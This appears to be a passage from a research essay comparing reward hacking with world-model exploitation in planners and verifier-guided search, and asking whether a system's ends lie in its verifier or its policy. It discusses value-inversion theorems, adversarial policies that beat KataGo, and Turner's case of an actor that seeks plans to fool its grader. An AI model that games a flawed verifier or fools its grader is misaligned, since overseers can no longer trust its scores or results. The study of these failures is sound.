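*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by analogy with the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Both definitions compare policies by their value J(π), the expected total reward of policy π. This value depends on the reward function R and on the dynamics T, the probabilities of each next state.

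- **Reward hacking.** Keep the dynamics fixed and compare the true reward R with a proxy R′. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies for which $J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$ but $J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$.
- **Model exploitation.** Keep the reward fixed and compare the real dynamics T with the learned dynamics T′. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which $J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$ but $J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$.

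In both cases, the proxy ranks two policies in the opposite order from their true values, which the paper calls a value inversion. In the first section's example, the planner predicted that plan B would beat plan A by 7 to 5, but plan B lost by 2 to 5. This is reward hacking if the reward head caused the mistake and model exploitation if the world model did. A robot can have both problems. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that planners exploited inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function. In pure reasoning, the text that each step will produce is known exactly, so only the reward can be wrong.

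Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the robot gets a proxy reward of 1 for each room. It will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would never rank a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

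The definitions are strict because they count an inversion between any two policies, including ones that no search would reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than some base policy. The choice of definition matters for best-of-N. In the earlier example where the top 5 per cent of answers by score are worthless, quality falls once N passes four, but it doesn't drop below the quality of a single answer until N reaches 14.

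### Why inversions are unavoidable

The paper's main theorem covers both failures. It applies to any two value functions that don't rank all policies the same way, provided neither gives every policy the same value. If the set of policies contains an open set, it also contains an inversion. This condition holds if the set includes some policy and every policy produced by slightly changing its action probabilities.

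The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect the two values. If a change raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form an inversion. Avoiding this requires both values to rise fastest in the same direction at every policy, in which case the two functions rank all policies identically. This last step is the difficult one, and it works because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space.

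Skalse and colleagues had already proved the result for rewards, using the fact that value is linear in the reward. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so dynamics needed a new proof. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain open sets.

Randomness in the policy makes inversions hard to avoid. Suppose proofs deserve a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a checker gives 1 to perfect proofs and 0 to all others. The checker never scores the worse of two proofs higher. But compare a policy that always writes half-right proofs with one that writes a perfect proof 30 per cent of the time and a worthless one otherwise. Their average true grades are 0.5 and 0.3, but the checker gives them averages of 0 and 0.3, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

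The theorem doesn't mean that best-of-N must eventually go wrong. Raising N moves the system along a single path through the space of policies, and that path contains no open set. If higher-scoring answers are better on average across the whole range of scores, the path has no inversions, although they exist elsewhere in the space.

### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

The paper also shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking. Let π be the policy that is better in reality and π′ the one that the faulty model prefers. Count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, giving later visits less weight, and call these counts F. The new reward is

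$$R' = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}.$$

Suppose there are only two combinations of state and action. Policy π visits the first 3 times and the second once, while π′ visits the first once and the second 3 times. The new reward is then −2 for the first and +2 for the second, so π gets −4 in total and π′ gets 4. π′ therefore scores higher in the real environment under the new reward, just as it did in the faulty model.

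This result is limited because the construction copies only one wrong ranking of two policies from the faulty model and ignores everything else about it. A hackable proxy is also easy to find, because reversing the sign of the true reward gives one whenever two policies differ in value. The construction therefore proves that a reward error could produce the same wrong preference, but a planner with a bad model may still behave quite differently from a planner with a bad reward.

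The paper gives a counterexample in the other direction. The true reward is 1 each time the agent takes action 1, and the proxy reward is 1 each time it takes action 2. The proxy therefore reverses the ranking of "always take action 1" and "always take action 2". A mistake about the dynamics could not cause this reversal, because each policy gets the same reward whatever state comes next. A verifier that gave points for neat layout would make the same kind of error, since it would misjudge text that the search had predicted perfectly.

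Another difference appears when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such set, there is a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the minor condition, missing from their proof, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that differed are tied. The tie loses the information about which policy is better, but it doesn't reverse their order. The pass-or-fail checker is a proxy of this kind when it judges single proofs.

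The same method can fail for dynamics. Rewards can be any numbers, but transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and affect value in a more complicated way, so changing them gradually may never produce a tie. The paper's counterexample has three policies. One earns the full reward at every step, one never earns any, and the third's total always falls between theirs. Every possible model gives this same ranking, so none can differ from the true ranking, even by a harmless tie. The counterexample shows that the guarantee can fail for dynamics, but it isn't a case of exploitation, because no model could lead a planner to choose the wrong one of these policies.

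### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

The strict definition treats ranking two policies in the wrong order by a millionth of a point the same as doing so by a large margin. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality, but worse by more than ε according to the model.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the risk of such an inversion depends on two quantities. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is the most reward a policy can collect in total when γ is the discount factor. The model error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, taken over all states and actions. The derivation relies on a bound that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved. If the reward function is known exactly, a policy's value in the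 model differs from its real value by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

In an inversion, the model's errors on the two policies must together exceed 2ε, so there can be none as long as B is no larger than ε. Setting B = ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this is 1 + √100, or 11 steps.

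The bound is tight, meaning that in some cases a longer horizon does allow a larger inversion. For example, suppose a machine with two buttons gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. The first button is harmless and the second breaks the machine 1 per cent of the time, but the model has them the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the harmless button is better by exactly 1 in reality and worse by exactly 1 in the model. Both differences are larger at any longer horizon.

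The safe horizon grows slowly as the model improves. At a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so reducing the model's error a hundredfold extends the horizon from 11 steps to 101. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333. Ruling out inversions larger than one eleventh of the maximum value, as in the example, would require its model to misplace no more than 0.03 per cent of the probability at any state and action. Agents can work well without meeting this standard because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the largest error recurs and always affects the reward.

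The formula doesn't apply directly to a verifier, because its derivation assumes a perfect reward and a learned verifier's errors are errors in the reward. A reasoning search has exact transitions, so δ is zero and the formula gives an infinite safe horizon, however bad the verifier is.

Lobel and Parr's full bound includes a term for reward error. If ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any step and the transitions are exact, the bound over h steps reduces to h × ε_R. A verifier that was never wrong by more than 0.01 would stay within a tolerance of 1 for 100 steps. Learned verifiers have no such guaranteed limit on their error. The one that gave 0.999 to a wrong answer about streaming services had an error close to 1, so the same tolerance allows only about one step. The bound also leaves out the number of candidates, which drives exploitation in best-of-N.

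Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that suits verifiers better. It uses the verifier's mean squared error over the policy's own answers, ε², and a coverage number C, which is larger the more rarely the policy writes the answers that the search is looking for. If the target is a single answer that the policy writes with probability p, then C = 1/p. In the worst case, any method of selecting answers falls short of the target by at least

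$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a verifier has a mean squared error of 0.01 and the policy produces the target answer once in 100 attempts, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for rarer answers makes a verifier's errors more damaging, much as planning further ahead does with a world model's errors.

### What feedback can repair

An agent that follows a plan that its model overrated reaches situations the model got wrong, and it can record what happens there and retrain the model. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating this cycle for harder games, where random play reaches only part of the environment. Replanning can limit the harm from model errors even before retraining. *Dream-MPC* found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step probably explain this.

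A reasoning system may never receive feedback on an answer it submits, so its verifier's error goes uncorrected unless someone grades the answer, as human labellers did for Lightman and colleagues. This difference from world-model agents comes from how people usually deploy the two kinds of system, since a world-model agent with frozen parts doesn't learn from its failures either.

When further experience is too dangerous or expensive to collect, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the world model by asking people which of two imagined sequences is more physically realistic. In its maze example, one agent reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. A person asked which agent did better at the task might choose the first and so reinforce the model's error. Marking solutions only by their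 final answers can similarly reinforce faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Training then makes the preferred sequence more probable under the model, relative to the other. RENEW starts its imagined sequences mostly in states where several copies of the model disagree, since a planner is most likely to find errors there. With 1,600 labels, the share of correct predictions in mazes of 10 by 10 cells rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the starting states were chosen uniformly. Learning a model from scratch was far less efficient, taking about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions, even when a program that knew the true dynamics did the labelling. The main experiments measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, but did not test whether planners exploited the repaired models less. Lutter and colleagues found that planners sometimes did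 worse with models that predicted better, which is a reason for caution.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the corresponding approach to rewards. It proves that, under its assumptions, the policy that scores highest on the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Under the stricter definition, with a large set of policies, a proxy would be safe only if it ranked every policy correctly.

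### Matching the remedies

Most remedies for one failure have a counterpart for the other.

| Remedy | For world-model errors | For verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Mark down states where several models disagree | Mark down unusual answers |
| Averaging | Average the reward over several models | Average many critiques |
| Less search | Plan fewer steps, make fewer adjustments | Draw fewer candidates |
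| Staying close to familiar data | Penalise departures from recorded behaviour | Penalise departures from the policy |
| Randomness | Train in a noisier model | Favour high scores without always taking the highest |

Huang and colleagues combine pessimism with staying close to the policy. Their method penalises the system for returning an answer much more often than the policy would write it. They prove that this achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework, and that drawing more candidates doesn't make the results worse. On GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic method did not decline.

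World-model planners use several versions of the same idea. Liu and colleagues allow a few adjustments to each proposed plan but penalise its distance from the original proposal. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) limit how far each action can go beyond the range of the demonstrations, so that imagined sequences stay where the model has data. Both fields use unfamiliarity as a proxy for an error that nobody can measure directly, and both risk rejecting a good plan or proof because it is unfamiliar.

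Averaging helps only with errors that differ from one model to the next. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, using several deterministic networks instead of one doubled the reward on the cup task and raised it by up to 20 per cent on the others. Using more than five networks helped little further, and planners could still exploit the group. Averaging 32 critiques from a single generative verifier is more obviously limited, because every critique can contain the same misconception.

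The two failures differ in whether a shorter horizon helps. Planning fewer steps makes a world model's predictions safer to rely on, but Cinquin and colleagues found that a verifier's scores are more reliable late in a solution. For a verifier, drawing fewer candidates is the closer equivalent to planning fewer steps.

### How much of the parallel holds

Only the claim about rankings has been proved. Both failures are value inversions, and for finite sets of states and actions, one theorem shows that both are unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. The theorem doesn't establish how large the inversions are or whether a search will find them. In both cases, scores rise while results stall, and similar remedies help, which is evidence for a looser analogy. Selecting candidates with high scores also favours overrated ones, whatever the source of the error, but no theorem derives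 the behaviour of one kind of search from that of the other.

Locating the error takes a different test in each case. When Lutter and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator, most of the planner's excess optimism disappeared. A reasoning search already has exact transitions, so the equivalent test is to replace its learned verifier with an exact checker. A web agent such as WebDreamer would need both tests, because it can mispredict the next page or misjudge a page it predicted correctly.

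## Are the ends in the verifier?

When a wrong answer gets a high score, the system has failed if its end is a correct answer, but succeeded if its end is a high score. Calling the answer an error therefore assumes that the system was aiming at something the score mismeasured. The verifier is the natural place to look for the end, because it ranks the options.

### Four answers and two verifiers

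Suppose a shop raises a price of £50 by 20 per cent and then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. A policy is asked for the final price and writes one of four answers. One verifier estimates the probability that the price is right, and another gives higher scores to answers with fewer words.

| | Answer | Policy's probability | Correctness score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50. | 30% | 0.05 | 1 |
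| B | It ends at £48. | 10% | 0.80 | 4 |
| C | The price rises to £60 and falls by £10, so it ends at £50. | 20% | 0.10 | 14 |
| D | The price rises to £60. Twenty per cent of £60 is £12, so the final price is £48. | 40% | 0.95 | 18 |

With the same policy and best-of-16 sampling, the system returns D in more than 99.9 per cent of runs when it uses the correctness verifier. When it uses the brevity verifier, it returns A, which is wrong, in 99.7 per cent of runs.

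Changing the policy instead would not change which answer ranks highest. If the policy wrote D only 10 per cent of the time, the system with the correctness verifier would find D less often, but would still return it in 81 per cent of runs.

The verifier also explains how each system responds when circumstances change, which is the test that separated ends from means in the cancelled bus example. If D is unavailable, the correctness system returns B, the other right answer. If A is unavailable, the brevity system also returns B, the next shortest. Their outputs now match, but if B were 20 words long, the correctness system would still return it and the brevity system would switch to C. Predicting this difference requires knowing which verifier each system uses.

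### A planner and a demon

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops a similar view of world-model agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He considers agents that judge imagined futures by what they have learned from past rewards. He concludes that an agent that plans ahead is generally "trying to do something", but generally not trying to maximize the reward signal.

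Byrnes pictures the agent as a planner called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that edits her desires. DEDRA stands for the planner with its learned reward and value predictions, and the demon stands for the training process that corrects those predictions. The demon can see the reward signal and how fully DEDRA thinks her desires are being met. If she desires something at 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon changes her desires to reduce the gap. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting her desire for whatever she is thinking about.

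On this picture, DEDRA and the demon together make up a reward-maximizing agent, while DEDRA alone acts on her desires. In verifier-guided search, the verifier's scores correspond to the desires, and the training that fits those scores to labels corresponds to the demon. That training ends when developers freeze the verifier and deploy the system. Only the part corresponding to DEDRA still runs, so Byrnes's reason for calling the whole a reward maximizer no longer applies.

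Learning may also stop early, because once a desire predicts reward accurately, there is no error left to correct. In Byrnes's example, a child learns that eating candy brings a certain reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The later discovery doesn't by itself make the child want the brain signals. Similarly, a verifier could learn to score tidy layout instead of reasoning, and if layout perfectly predicted correct answers in the training data, further training on that data would not correct it.

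Byrnes also points out that it is hard to read ends off a value function. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, he took it out without knowing why. He suspects the brain evaluates a thought the same way whether it is appealing for its own sake or for what it leads to. A verifier that scores prefixes has the same limitation, because a score of 0.8 doesn't distinguish how good the prefix itself is from how good its likely continuations are.

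### What reward does in training

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers, because reward works during training by strengthening the computations that led to it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

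In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button triggers the reward. If the robot pressed the button itself, training would make it more likely to do so again, but its present habits give it no reason to want that. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less tempting to assume that the agent must want reward.

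One objection is that training selects agents for getting high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching the only red object in a maze, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. These replies show that selection for reward doesn't guarantee a reward optimizer, but not that one is unlikely. Turner accepts that trained agents may care about reward to some extent.

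The essay also covers less than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted the analysis to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model, though he has since said that the lesson applies more widely. He names AIXI, an idealised agent that can't be built in practice, as an explicit reward maximizer. He also says he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. For verifier-guided search, the essay supports only the limited conclusion that the search need not pursue the labels that trained its verifier.

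### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder case because it plans using a network that learned from the results of its games. In online exchanges with Turner, the writer known as Gwern argued that AlphaZero does pursue its reward. As the search grows, it reaches finished games, where the rules give the true result, and these results override the network's errors as they pass back up the tree. On this view, the network is a cache, a store of results that saves the search from working everything out again but doesn't change what it calculates.

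Gwern cites the way such programs play as evidence. When ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because the search passes back only wins and losses, not the margin. A program that pursued captured pieces for their own sake wouldn't do this.

Turner replied that searching with a learned evaluator doesn't make the whole system pursue the signal that trained the evaluator. The system might instead pursue something correlated with that signal, "like winning or capturing pieces". The sacrifices are evidence against it pursuing captures, but not against it pursuing winning. Winning is an event on the board, and the reward is the number that records it. In normal play the two always occur together, so we can't tell from the games which one the system pursues, and Gwern and Turner are partly arguing about different things.

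They also disagree about how much the search contributes. Turner would call reward the target if most of the system's optimization came from searching on actual reward, but he points out that AlphaZero was extremely good without its search. Both parts matter in KataGo, a Go program that also combines a network with tree search. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's strongest network at the time was comparable to a top-100 European player when it played without search, and much stronger than the best humans when it used 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move. A strong network also fits Gwern's view, since a good cache would play well by itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well using its policy alone, and suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

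### How fast does search correct the network?

Gwern's argument depends on what happens as the search grows without limit, while the KataGo study tested searches of a size people can run. The team trained an adversary to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured, although it lost to human amateurs.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
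| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, as Gwern would predict, but very slowly. The adversary still won most games when KataGo's search was increased about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, a setting at which each move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. These figures are close to the worst case, because the adversary had learned to steer towards positions that KataGo misjudges. Search helped more against some later attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that three adversaries did well against victims using 512 visits, but their win rates dropped sharply when the victims searched more.

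Gwern also expects training to correct the network. KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of practice games started from positions of this kind. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated version using 32 visits. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits. Training had fixed the errors that the first adversary exploited, but similar ones remained.

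### Where a language model's search ends

Whether search can correct errors depends on what scores the ends of the branches. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero takes the result of a finished game from the rules, while MuZero uses its network's prediction even when the game is over. A larger search in AlphaZero therefore includes more true results. In MuZero it adds more predictions, which may be accurate but don't become more so with further search, and the search converges on the best move according to the learned model.

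The same difference applies to language models. Suppose a verifier gives a dead-end prefix a score of 0.9, and the search completes the prefix nine times, each time with a wrong solution. If an exact checker scores those solutions at 0, the average of all ten scores falls to 0.09 and the search moves to other prefixes. If a learned verifier scores each solution at 0.9, the average stays at 0.9 and the search keeps extending the same prefix. More search brings the scores of prefixes closer to the scores of finished solutions, which makes them more accurate only if the finished solutions are scored accurately.

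Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for a search that finishes with an exact check, such as a search for formal proofs in Lean. There, the learned verifier guides the search toward proofs that Lean will accept, but a large enough search can find a valid proof even if the verifier ranks it low, so the verifier looks more like a means than an end. When a learned verifier also scores the finished answers, nothing in the search can correct its mistakes, and the case for placing the end in the verifier is much stronger.

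### Aiming at the grade

Even if the end is in the verifier, it could be either what the verifier measures or the measurement itself. Turner argues that the difference matters a great deal. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Developers who want diamonds might train a grader to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor to care only about getting high ratings. Turner objects that this actor cares about the ratings and not about diamonds. A plan that fools the grader serves the actor's purpose as well as one that would produce many diamonds, and a more capable actor is better at finding plans that fool the grader.

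He illustrates this with a mother who can choose whether her child cares about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Both versions of the child study at first, but the second learns that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings when the child spends time near the teacher. This child can raise its ratings just by finding where the mother's judgement is already wrong, without tampering with her judgement.

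Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans as such. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to choose. The evaluation becomes the end only if the person searches for whatever plan would get the highest rating, whether or not it would be fun.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that giving the child values directly carries a similar risk. The mother might accidentally produce a child who values challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors, and it could examine the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

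Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect either. In Turner's view, an agent that cares about diamonds may stumble on a misleading plan but has a reason to avoid one, while an agent that cares about ratings has a reason to look for one. Shah objected that if training had accidentally rewarded pictures of diamonds, the agent would pursue pictures just as hard. Turner's point holds for an agent that already has the right values, but Shah's example shows that giving an agent those values may be just as difficult as building a good grader.

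Another participant separated two claims in Turner's argument. The first, that a planner chooses what its evaluation favours, is almost trivially true. The second, much stronger claim is that the planner has a concept of its own evaluator and aims to make it produce a high number. Turner replied that he found no real disagreement with this.

Best-of-N sampling fits only the weaker claim, because neither the policy nor the search looks for ways to raise an answer's score. It still exploits verifiers, so verifier exploitation isn't evidence that a system has high scores as its end. A policy trained against the verifier is closer to Turner's actor. But if *Reward is not the optimization target* is right, that training need not give the policy high scores as an end either.

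### Does a verifier predict or prefer?

A correctness verifier outputs a probability, which is more like a belief than a desire, so the verifier may not be the right kind of thing to contain an end. Similarly, a forecast of the probability of rain is useful both to a farmer who wants rain and to a walker who doesn't.

The four answers about the price show the same thing. A teacher who needs a wrong option for a multiple-choice test could use the correctness verifier and take the lowest-scoring answer, A, which is also the answer the brevity verifier would score highest. The correctness verifier hasn't changed, but the search now selects wrong answers. So the rule that selects the highest score is at least part of what makes the system pursue correct answers.

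This weakens the argument from replacing the verifier. A driver given a different map may end up somewhere else while still trying to reach the same destination. Similarly, replacing a correctness verifier with a more accurate one changes some of the system's answers, but it would be odd to say that the system's end had changed. Replacing it with a brevity verifier is different, because the new score doesn't estimate correctness. A change in output therefore shows that the verifier affects the answers, but not whether it contains the system's end or only information about how to reach it.

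Byrnes's definition of desire is too broad to settle whether the ends are in the verifier. He counts as a desire everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration. A verifier that decides between two answers fits this definition, but so would a belief about which answer is right. The definition is useful for describing how a planner works, but it doesn't separate ends from beliefs about how to reach them.

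A better reply is that the end lies in the verifier and the selection rule together. The rule "take the highest" has no content without scores, and the scores don't determine which action to take until a rule uses them. On this account, the verifier supplies what the end is about, and the rule makes it something the system pursues.

Even that may leave something out. Aronowitz (2025) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values are not just its representations of reward or expected value. For people and other animals, values can also lie in how the agent divides up the possibilities. Some searches divide up answers in a similar way. Weighted best-of-N, for example, treats solutions with the same final answer as one option, whatever their reasoning. The designers made that choice when they wrote the search, so it isn't contained in the verifier's scores.

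The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about reward in people. Reward is supposed to provide simple signals for learning and also to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. De Font Reaulx proposes separating these two roles. Verifier-guided search already does this to some extent, since labels provide the learning signal and the search maximizes the score. But if the score is a belief, it is still unclear whether it can be an ultimate goal.

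### A mistake or a different end?

Suppose the correctness verifier gives a wrong answer a score of 0.97, and the search returns it. The output is the same whether the system made a mistake or achieved a different end, so more examples of the same kind won't show which happened. Tests that give the system new information or new options might.

| Test | If it made a mistake | If it has a different end |
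|---|---|---|
| Add a calculation showing that the answer is wrong | The score falls | The score stays high |
| Compare tidy wrong answers with untidy right ones | The score follows correctness once the evidence is clear | The score follows tidiness |
| Offer a cheap exact check before submitting | The system runs it | The system has no reason to run it |

The brevity verifier fails the first test because no evidence about the price changes the number of words, so it would be misleading to call its choice of "£50" a mistake about the price. KataGo does much better. In games it lost to the adversary, it typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, then reversed its prediction, often just one move before losing the ring of stones. More search also made it judge decisive positions more accurately. KataGo therefore seems to have been wrong about whether it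 was winning.

The second test is less conclusive than it looks. Someone who trusts well-dressed doctors too much has a mistaken belief about medicine, not a desire for good clothes. Similarly, a verifier that overrates tidy answers could be using tidiness as a poor clue to correctness rather than treating it as an end. We could distinguish the two by checking whether the verifier stops relying on tidiness after learning that it is a poor clue. This check could work on a verifier still in training, but a frozen one can only respond to what is in the text it scores.

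The third test doesn't apply to ordinary best-of-N, which can't choose whether to run a checker. It works for a system that can call a checker, but developers may have trained that system to run checks routinely. It would be stronger evidence if the system ran checks when they were likely to overturn its answer and skipped them when they couldn't, even in situations unlike its training.

These tests may not decide between the two readings for a frozen verifier that outputs a single number. One could then appeal to its training. If its labels recorded whether the final answer was right, 0.97 for answer C is a bad prediction by the standard of those labels. But the people who chose the labels set that standard, and the verifier could have exactly the same parameters if they had been trying to measure something else that matched correctness on every training example.

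## Are the ends in the policy?

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes every candidate, including any reasons, and the verifier can only choose among them. In answer D to the price question, the policy worked out that 20 per cent of £60 is £12 in order to reach £48. Finding the £12 was a means to finding the £48, and that structure is in the policy's answer, not in the score of 0.95. This is the strongest case for placing the ends in the policy, since no other part of the system takes steps towards anything.

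The policy also limits what selection can achieve. If it produces a particular answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including that answer (1 − 0.999^100). An even chance takes 693 samples, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000. If the policy never produces anything that serves some end, choosing among its answers can't make the system pursue that end.

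The limit is much looser when the search scores each step. Suppose the rare answer has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, so it writes the whole answer about once in 1,000 attempts. A search that draws ten candidates per step and keeps the best one finds the answer 99 per cent of the time, provided the verifier always ranks a right step first. This search writes 100 steps, while sampling 100 complete answers would take 1,000 steps.

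A limit on the possible outcomes doesn't show where the end is, either. A diner can order only what the kitchen cooks, but the preferences are still the diner's. The argument from reasons is better, though written reasons don't always affect the answer in the way they seem to. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of passages in which a model appears to check its earlier reasoning, and most of these checks had little effect on the final answer. Showing that the ends are in the policy therefore requires evidence about how the policy behaves when circumstances change, or about what happens inside it.

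### Do language agents want anything?

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about language agents, which are language models wrapped in software that stores memories, goals and plans as text and feeds them back to the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that these agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their main example is a character in Smallville, a simulated town. The character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

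Three of the theories they consider are:

- **Dispositionalism.** To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
- **Interpretationism.** A system has a desire if its behaviour makes sense as the rational behaviour of something with that desire.
- **Representationalism.** A desire is an internal representation with the right content and the right effects on behaviour. In Smallville, this is an English sentence in a file.

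None of these theories requires a verifier, so removing the verifier need not remove a desire. On the first two, whether the desire remains depends on how the policy then behaves. Without any search, the policy in the price example gives the right price half the time and £50 the other half, which is at best a weak disposition to get the price right. On the third theory, the best candidate for a desire is probably the prompt's instruction to find the final price, which remains after the verifier is removed.

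But the Smallville example also counts against the idea that the ends are in the policy. The town has 25 characters, each a separate language agent, according to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate. They all use the same language model, so the party is no more the model's end than the other 24 characters' goals are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. In another essay, *language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they stress that language agents' goals are in readable text. Editing that text would change what a character pursues without changing the policy.

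In the PhilPeople abstract of "The agency in language agents", the philosopher Patrick Butlin points out that it isn't obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. According to the slides from Sorbonne Université, he counts a system as an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. A system has this sensitivity if information about its goals changes it in ways that make it more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals over several steps.

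Butlin treats a basic chatbot as a borderline case, because whether it passes depends on how systematically it learns from the text in its prompt. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback passes, although its training scored responses to single prompts rather than whole conversations. The Smallville characters also pass. The clearest case is Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and learns from them.

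By this test, the verifier in a frozen best-of-N system adds little, because choosing among finished answers doesn't change how the policy writes the next one. The policy is about as much of an agent without the verifier as with it, and how much depends largely on its training. In an earlier paper, "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), Butlin argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not.

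Butlin thinks desire requires more than agency. He uses the case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing good about doing so. Intuitively, Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, even though his state of mind and his beliefs together make him do it. Butlin therefore adds two conditions. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, and it must acquire and revise them through processes that tend to make them coherent. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Adding a verifier to a policy wouldn't help it meet this condition, since the designers also choose the verifier and the search never revises it. Whether a policy meets the first condition depends on what it learned in training.

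### Training the policy on what the search finds

Developers often train a policy on the results of its own search, as AlphaZero does after every game. Suppose its network gives two moves probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the search then visits the first move 200 times and the second 600 times. Training moves the probabilities towards 25 and 75 per cent. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero also trains its value estimates on the results of finished games, which keeps the whole process directed at winning.

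The equivalent for language models is best-of-N distillation, which trains the policy to write answers like those that best-of-N selects. If the training worked perfectly, one answer from the new policy would be as good as the best of N from the old one. Further rounds multiply the effect, since the best of 16 answers from a policy that already matches best-of-16 is as good as the best of 256 from the original.

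Consider again a policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, now with an exact checker choosing the answers:

| Rounds of best-of-16 distillation | Equivalent N | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
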